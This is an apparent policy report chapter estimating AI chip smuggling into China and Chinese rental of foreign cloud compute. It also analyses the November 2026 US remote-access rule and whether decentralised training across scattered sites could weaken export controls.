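C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and trade data. That count would miss servers that smugglers declared as something else.

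### From known cases to a total

Every smuggled chip leaves the legitimate supply chain outside China and then reaches a user in China. Nobody can observe the whole trade, so Epoch AI makes a separate estimate of its size from each of these stages. The diversion estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing abroad, and the resale estimate starts with dealers who sell banned chips in China. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

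The diversion estimate rests on a dozen cases from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so these two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that are false or exaggerated, and for cases that nobody has discovered. In simplified form:

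T = r × Σ(cᵢ × aᵢ) ÷ d

Here aᵢ is the computing power allegedly diverted in case i, cᵢ is the share of it that reached China, r is the general accuracy of the reports, and d is the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that has been discovered.

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints gives:

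(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

The last term covers the ten smaller cases, with no discount. Epoch AI's middle value for the accuracy of reports is 80 per cent, which lowers the figure to about 153,000 H100-equivalents. Any higher estimate depends on how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

| Detection rate | Rough total reaching China, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,530,000 |
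| 25 per cent | 612,000 |
| 60 per cent | 255,000 |
| 80 per cent | 191,000 |

Epoch AI estimates diversion with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the results. The median estimate is 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the table's rough sums gives results close to both ends of that interval, so the detection rate seems to matter more than all the other assumptions combined.

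Epoch AI gives inconsistent figures for the rate. The main text gives a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives a median of 24.5 per cent and a range of 10 to 60 per cent. The difference mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, because a rate of 60 per cent implies about a third more smuggling than a rate of 80 per cent.

The assumed detection rate of 25 per cent draws partly on research on tax evasion, where investigators detect about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. Epoch AI expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than drug smugglers because catching a repeat offender can expose all the earlier deals. That is reasonable, but tax evaders don't have to move tonnes of equipment through ports, and nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. A single undiscovered scheme the size of the Supermicro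 case would also greatly change the estimate.

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate buyers with different suppliers. The December indictment later linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro case, so the estimate may count some chips twice. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were already in the Supermicro total, the rough estimate at a 25 per cent detection rate would fall from 612,000 to about 434,000. Complete overlap seems unlikely, because the Megaspeed figure comes from hardware that the company imported itself.

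### Counting the shops

Selling banned chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Epoch AI estimates sales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each generally selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

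If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips a year, they would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI thinks that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through dealers and that companies arrange the rest privately, which would bring the yearly total to about 146,000. The number of dealers matters less than how many chips each one sells. The same 75 dealers would sell 37,500 chips a year if they averaged 500 each, and 375,000 if they averaged 5,000.

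Epoch AI allows that sales may have been much larger for a few months in 2025. In April the United States stopped unlicensed exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and it lifted the restriction in July. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China during those months. One reseller, Gate of the Era, allegedly handled almost $400 million of that.

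The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The result is 660,000, which is closer to the resale estimate than to the diversion estimate of 530,000 despite the weighting. This can happen when a few possible values are very large. For example, if two estimates are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, each has a median of 2, but the average of one draw from each has a median of 5.

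Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The narrower range is justified only if the estimates' errors have different causes. Both estimates depend on press reports, and several of the same deals appear in both, including William's 2,400 chips, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their computing power tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, equates a B200 to about 2.5 H100s, so smugglers can bring in far more computing power without moving many more chips.

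### Three estimates that share their evidence

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an earlier estimate for 2024 alone. It modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy directly from manufacturers, and send some of the chips to China. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers claimed to have stock equivalent to around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

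ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added a similar simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

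The intervals overlap, and much of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a larger share of Blackwells. ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100. Epoch AI thinks about a third of those were older, much weaker A100s, which would make the 140,000 chips equivalent to about 103,000 H100s.

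The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the same work, and all three draw on many of the same newspaper investigations. The estimates can also change substantially when a new case comes to light. After the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

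Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is far more than a few students could have carried in their luggage. Smuggling on this scale means the controls have failed to deny China large numbers of advanced chips. Whether they have denied China any of the capabilities those chips provide also depends on the chips it makes, buys legally or rents.

### What smuggled chips cost

Buyers seem to pay a large markup. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two of its cases with both prices available, one buyer paid about $230 million for servers worth $180 million, and another paid $103 million for servers worth about $50 million.

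If lost shipments were the only reason for a price 1.5 times the normal one, a third of the goods would have to disappear on the way, so much of the premium probably has other causes, such as middlemen's fees and scarcity. Paying this premium on all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, at the average price in the Supermicro case, would have cost buyers roughly $7 billion to $15 billion extra. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the controls have made large-scale computing considerably more expensive for Chinese companies that rely on smuggled chips.

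However, CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article reporting that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. That is hard to explain if chips were desperately scarce in China at the time. The premium may have grown since then, particularly during the H20 restrictions.

Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's support. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of them, and that it isn't clear how well other engineers could repair one. Two laboratories with the same number of H100s may therefore get different amounts of work out of them.

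### A few large buyers or many small ones?

The known cases suggest that a few large operations bring in most of the chips, while many dealers sell them. If that is right, governments should watch the large importers, because closing one shop in Shenzhen would barely affect the supply, while stopping a company that imports tens of thousands of chips could leave many shops with nothing to sell.

But large operations are also easier to find. A $2.5 billion customer appears in a manufacturer's accounts and attracts journalists, while a businessman with one server may go unnoticed. Suppose investigators have found half of the computing power that moves in large schemes but only a twentieth of what moves in small ones. Using Epoch AI's figures before any discounts, the two large cases would then imply a total of 504,000 H100-equivalents, and the ten smaller ones a total of 600,000. These detection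 rates are invented, but they show that the known cases are compatible with most chips arriving in small batches.

Large operations have some advantages that a small dealer can't easily copy. To order tens of thousands of chips, a buyer needs access to billions of dollars, a plausible data-centre business, and a manufacturer willing to supply it when legitimate customers also want the chips. Friends inside the manufacturer help, and prosecutors allege Company-1 had them. If the chip trade has hubs, they probably form around money and credibility, which take longer to replace than a company name.

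A government that accepts this reasoning would put most of its effort into the largest buyers in a handful of countries. There can't be many companies in South-East Asia with a believable need for 50,000 advanced chips, so investigators could examine each one closely. They would have to check who owns the buyer and who pays, because banning a company does little if someone else can order on its behalf. Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), and prosecutors accuse Shao of using his own companies to hide orders for Megaspeed.

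If a large smuggler stops operating, medium-sized ones could replace some of its supply. Matching Company-1 would take about eight operations the size of the $300 million California case. Together they would need more people and paperwork, which would give investigators more chances to find them. But BIS would have to investigate them all with limited resources. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget.

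The price of smuggled chips after the arrests of March 2026, adjusted for changes in legal supply, would be the best evidence of how much the market depended on its largest suppliers. A lasting rise would suggest heavy dependence. The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI all end by December 2025, so they don't yet cover this period.

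## Can rented computing abroad replace chips a country cannot buy?

A Chinese laboratory can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting them in a data centre abroad, sending its data and code over the internet, and downloading the finished weights. Such remote access was usually legal before November 2026, and it has probably given Chinese companies at least as much computing power as smuggling has.

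### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply when an item changes hands or crosses a border, and renting out a chip over a network involves neither. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. BIS also took the view that letting people abroad use a program on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it.

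The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, so ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, couldn't buy Nvidia servers for its own data centre in Norway without one. It could, however, rent the same servers in another company's data centre. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted such arrangements, but BIS dropped it in May 2025 and leasing stayed legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*.

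Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to chip export licences but had not done so. It had less power over data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Gardizy, in *China's Nvidia Loophole*, reported that some big Chinese companies, including ByteDance, had used this route or tried to.

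Some rentals were illegal even then. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese magazine report on the growing risks of using South-East Asian data centres, gives two examples: companies on the Entity List renting restricted computing power without a licence, and customers using shell companies to deceive the provider about who controls them.

### What Chinese companies have rented

The reported deals vary widely in size. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tan cites. In December 2025 the internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Tan adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia, and that many Chinese customers there have signed five-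 to seven-year contracts.

Tencent has since made a much larger deal. In *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, Downing (2026) reports that Tencent is renting 100,000 chips in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle for five years. That works out at about $1.60 per chip per hour, which Downing puts at 43 per cent below the usual rate for an H100. Neither company has said which chips Tencent is renting.

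ByteDance's rental in Norway shows how hard it can be for outsiders to identify a customer. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a contract between Nscale, a British cloud company, and Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filing to sell shares in the United States didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

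People in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese developers now train models abroad and run them at home. Training needs large numbers of the best chips for a few months, while a trained model can run on weaker ones. So only the training has to happen outside China, and the developer can transfer the trained model back over a network.

The United States began to look closely at rented computing abroad after Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of evading export controls by training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's AI progress came from self-reliance and cooperation.

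A few days later the enforcement arm of BIS began a review, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. BIS is compiling one list of countries where black markets send chips on to China and another of countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for enforcement staff, because remote access was still legal.

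By November, Chinese companies expected the route to close. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity abroad and that others had approached data-centre operators. Capacity was already becoming scarcer. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million.

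### Between 670,000 and 9 million

Nobody publishes the total computing power that Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that they could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

The high figure starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American laboratories use leaves 11 million, and a further adjustment for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent. The low figure is the total that journalists have found Chinese companies renting.

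The range is wide because King's two figures measure different things. Nine million is the whole rental market, so Chinese companies could reach that figure only if nobody else rented anything. The low figure leaves out every deal journalists haven't discovered, though it could be too high if some reported contracts are for machines that aren't running yet. King thinks the actual figure is probably around 670,000, which would increase China's computing power by more than 60 per cent.

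Other estimates are also near the low end. King cites a ChinaTalk simulation that put rented computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk puts China's total available computing power, including rentals, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so rentals would make up more than a third. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on South China Morning Post reporting, also gives 1 million for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That forecast was published a few weeks before the United States changed the rules.

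A few customers probably account for much of the total. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the INF Tech deal, the Norwegian deal and Tencent's Japanese deal come to about 48,000 H100-equivalents. Tencent's contract with Oracle adds 100,000 if the chips are H100s and 250,000 if they are B200s. That contract is at least twice as large as the other three deals combined, and a single undiscovered contract of that size would noticeably change any estimate.

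### What the November rule requires

The November rule requires a licence for the chips that go into a data centre, not for renting out their computing power. In outline, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also covers computers containing the chips, and related software and technology.

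"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. With H100s at 15,824 each, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

This is just under 95 standard servers of eight chips each, or about 300 B200s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country such as Switzerland could have imported up to 790,000,000 TPP over three years, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates with about 50,000 H100s. The new threshold is less than a sixtieth of that.

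The threshold is low enough to cover all of the deals described above by a wide margin:

| Customer and place | Chips reported | Approximate multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | 7 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 8 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 49 |
| Tencent, South-East Asia | 100,000 of unknown type | 130 if H100s, 330 if B200s |

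TPP measures how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how much it uses in total. A company that rents 750 H100s all year stays under the limit and gets about 6.6 million chip-hours, while one that rents 2,000 for a weekend exceeds the limit and gets fewer than 100,000.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two of its own buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as networked sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest.

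The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The control still applies after a chip is delivered. If an operator in Norway buys 1,024 H100s for local banks and later wants to rent them all to a company in Beijing, it needs a licence for the change of use.

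The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show users, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems. The chips that run these systems can also be switched to training language models, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run.

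Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. That threat is serious for a cloud company that expects to buy the next generation of chips, but much weaker for a small operator that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

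The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. It exempts companies headquartered in America, but the limit on renting to Chinese customers has no such exemption. Oracle could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but its chip supplier would still need a licence if it knew that Tencent would be renting thousands of the chips. The Commerce Department can add more countries to the requirement, and it has threatened to impose import restrictions on those that tolerate evasion.

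### Sixty-six small contracts

Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to use 50,000 H100s and rents 758 from each of 66 operators. If the operators are unconnected and have no other Chinese customers, each stays just under the threshold, and the rentals don't require anyone to get a licence.

As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, the threshold applies to the total computing that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to Chinese companies, not to the total that one Chinese company rents from different operators. Ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would put a single operator over the limit, but one customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without putting any of them over it.

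The laboratory might link the sites by training one model across them, which is technically difficult. BIS could then argue that the sites were sharing work as a single whole. But each operator would see only its own machines and some encrypted traffic, and an exporter can't easily know what a customer's customer has connected. A laboratory can also do many useful things without linking the sites, such as running small experiments or serving a finished model to users.

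Only the laboratory would have a full list of its contracts. Operators know who pays them and how many chips each customer uses. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that standard billing already lets operators measure and limit this use. But an operator in Norway has no reason to compare customer lists with an operator in Brazil, and King knows of no provider that tells the US government how much computing Chinese companies rent.

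Shell companies would make the pattern even harder to spot. If each operator has a one in ten chance of discovering the real customer and ending the contract, the laboratory would lose about seven of its 66 contracts and have to replace them. If it rents everywhere through the same shell company, one discovery could expose all 66. Tan mentions anonymous shell companies, software that hides a user's location and splitting work between data centres as ways to defeat customer checks. People have already tried small rentals. Zuhair's *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips* describes engineers using decentralised rental services during the Biden administration.

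Splitting the work, though, would leave each contract too small to be much use for frontier training. A run that takes 50,000 H100s three months would take 758 of them more than sixteen years. The licence requirement for the five countries also makes it harder to set up many small operators there, because a new Malaysian company needs a licence for its first advanced chips even if it never plans to serve Chinese customers. The laboratory would have to rely on chips already in those countries, American-owned data centres, or operators in places such as Norway and Japan.

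The rule should therefore work fairly well against the renting seen so far, in which large companies sign contracts for thousands of chips with providers that want to keep buying from Nvidia. It would do little to stop a patient customer who rents from dozens of small suppliers. BIS could add up each customer's rentals only if the operators reported them, and the reports would help little if the customer used a different name for each rental.

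### The argument over the rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments. BIS usually writes its own rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on this one and wrote it. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the rule without asking for comments beforehand. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to respond.

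There is a strong case for applying the same controls to rented chips as to exported ones. If the aim is to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model, whether the chips are in Shanghai or Johor makes little difference. Supporters also argue that renting weakens the bargaining value of chip licences, because a company that can rent Blackwells has less reason to make concessions for the weaker H200.

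Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms can use to twelve times. Limits on renting would account for only part of the increase, because the scenario also assumes that the United States stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

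Critics worry most about how foreign customers and governments will respond. Nvidia argues that access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Tan adds that checks on customers cost cloud companies money and could encourage data centres in South-East Asia to buy Chinese chips instead, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export. China could also retaliate. After the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American arms makers need for magnets.

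Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS had the legal authority to regulate cloud computing at all, since Congress had built its powers around the movement of goods. The new rule avoids much of this problem by licensing the chips. The legal argument for the rule is weakest for machines that were already abroad, and Morrison Foerster calls what BIS wrote about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects of industry comments.

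The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's legal authority over rented computing. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS could then penalise a provider for the rental itself, but the bill wouldn't require it to write any particular rule. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate had not approved it by mid-November.

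It would also cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule doesn't. Tan warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. That might partly suit Washington, because US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This is probably one reason Chinese companies have preferred to rent elsewhere. A ban would deny these companies the computing power, but the agencies would also lose the information they could have collected from the rentals.

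### Renting compared with owning

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists the practical disadvantages of renting chips: limited supply, delays over long-distance connections, less freedom to customise the system and, in some cases, queues. The delays matter less in training than they might seem to, because the chips that constantly exchange results are in the same building. Renting also has an advantage over using smuggled servers without the manufacturer's support, because the provider repairs the machines.

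For a company that can choose, renting chips may well be a cheaper way to get around the ban than smuggling them. Tencent's deal with Oracle comes to $70,000 a chip over five years, presumably including the building, electricity and maintenance. If an H100 normally costs $30,000, a smuggled one costs between $45,000 and $60,000 at the markup Epoch AI gives, and the buyer must still pay to house, power and maintain it.

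However, the customer can lose access at any time. If BIS refuses a licence and Oracle ends the contract after 18 months, Tencent loses three and a half years of computing. A buyer of smuggled chips keeps them until they break, unless the Chinese authorities seize them. The provider can also record when a customer uses the chips and how many, while a foreign government may never find out what a smuggled server is used for.

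Ending a contract doesn't take away the models a customer has already trained, though. Any model that Tencent trained in those 18 months would already be in China, and investigators would have no smuggled hardware to seize, because the chips never left their permitted location. A cut-off therefore works best against a laboratory that needs to train a new model every few months to keep up, and is much less effective against one that already has the model it wants.

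Renting is also a poor substitute for owning in some military work. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions need chips on site. An army would take a considerable risk by developing weapons on servers that a foreign company can inspect or switch off. For commercial laboratories, renting has been close to a full replacement for the chips they can't buy, but the United States can now cut off much of that access.

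## Could a frontier model be trained on many scattered sites?

To build a frontier model in a reasonable time, the hypothetical Chinese laboratory with 50,000 H100s rented from 66 operators would have to train it across all 66 sites at once. It probably could, because new training methods have greatly reduced the data that must pass between sites, though it might waste more than half of its computing power.

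### Eight days for one update

In the usual training method, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the same batch of data. Each group calculates small adjustments to all the model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The groups then average their adjustments and apply the result. No group can start the next batch until every group has exchanged a set of adjustments as large as the model.

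DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters. If each adjustment takes up 32 bits, and a site has to both send and receive a full set, the data for one step comes to:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that sending the data for one training step would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. A full training run of about 235,000 steps would therefore take some 5,000 years.

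A rack of 72 Nvidia chips in a data centre can exchange 28.8 trillion bits a second with other racks, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. At that speed the same data takes 1.5 seconds to send. A 60-day run has about 22 seconds for each step, so it can absorb that delay.

### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets sites work alone for longer. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure. Every site starts with the same model and trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps. It then works out how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these movements:

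Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

M is the number of sites, θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round, and θ_m is site m's copy at the end. An "outer" step uses Δ to update the shared model, usually with some momentum from earlier rounds. Each site then receives the updated model and starts the next round.

If sites exchange data every 500 steps instead of after every step, they send 500 times less in total. But for a model of DeepSeek's size, each exchange still takes eight days, while 500 steps at 22 seconds each take only three hours, so each exchange must also contain less data.

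Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so the saving was:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times

Each site kept a record of what it had left out of an update and added it to later ones. By the same rough calculation, sending only part of each update would cut DeepSeek's eight days to about 80 minutes. Sites can also keep training while the data moves. The estimate is only an illustration, because it assumes an exchange every 500 steps, while Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30.

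The copies of the model diverge while the sites train separately, and averaging them loses some of the progress. Charles and colleagues measured this effect on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight copies, error on unseen text was 3.9 per cent higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model, but only 1.1 per cent higher for the largest. With two copies, the largest model did very slightly better than with ordinary training.

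Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight wastes computing power by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the factor for M sites is:

1.5^(log₈ M)

The formula gives a penalty factor of about 6 for 10,000 sites and 2.3 for the laboratory's 66. The laboratory's 50,000 H100s would therefore do the work of about 22,000, and a three-month run would take nearly seven months. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the small models and few copies behind the formula, and the penalty may be lower for a frontier model because it fell as models grew. The connections would not be much of an obstacle, since a compressed exchange for a model of DeepSeek's size would take about half a minute over a business line of 10 gigabits per second.

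Sites don't have to keep pace with each other either. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a central program merged updates from whichever sites were ready. Models with up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did as well on tests as models trained in the ordinary way. In a smaller experiment, the method also worked with two generations of Google chips running at different speeds, which would suit a buyer whose chips came from many sources. Google DeepMind (2026) used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

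### The largest runs so far

Researchers measure the computing used in a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The table compares Llama 2, which Meta trained in the ordinary way, with three models trained over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The compute figures for Consilience and Llama 2 use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of text, in the training data.

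| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, up to 20 of them at a time, and each was expected to have eight or more B200s. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy for 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1. Anyone could join Covenant-72B, so a program checked whether each participant's updates improved the model.

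Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 with little more than half the computing power, though it did worse on several other tests. The two teams used different training data and methods, so scattering the work may still have made training less efficient.

Twenty participants with eight B200s each have 160 chips, about half of what one data centre can rent to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule requires a licence. Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap with the newest models is probably wider, since frontier runs keep growing.

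These runs were all pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from scored answers, is easier to spread across sites because separate machines can generate the answers. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further in this way. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which the resulting model seemed to do worse than the original, possibly for reasons unrelated to the use of scattered machines.

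### One company with several large sites

Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to stop conflating "distributed" and "decentralised" training. In distributed training, a single organisation coordinates distant sites, while in decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge. A state that trains on hidden clusters would also be coordinating distant sites, but its secrecy raises a separate problem.

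Companies link their own sites mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several data centres. Epoch AI sketched a much bigger example, with 23 sites in the eastern United States, 10 gigawatts of power and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each training step would take just under five seconds and each exchange between sites about 0.22 seconds, so training wouldn't need DiLoCo. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings, and add at most five days to a 100-day run.

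The plan assumes that coordination inside each site will not be a problem. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data between and within chips would make three-month runs inefficient above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the 23-site run would need 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But even 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Splitting training across sites does little to weaken export controls. Each site would draw hundreds of megawatts, so it would be about as easy to find as any other large data centre, and linking sites doesn't give a company any more chips. It could help a Chinese company that had enough chips but had spread them over several cities. Kryś and colleagues likewise argue that low-communication training in general changes how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need. They expect controls on chips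 to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

### Hidden clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who hides from a regulator by training on many small sites. Each site has an internet connection of 100 megabits per second and the computing power of at most 16 H100s, the limit for unregistered clusters in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The developer has about two years to finish.

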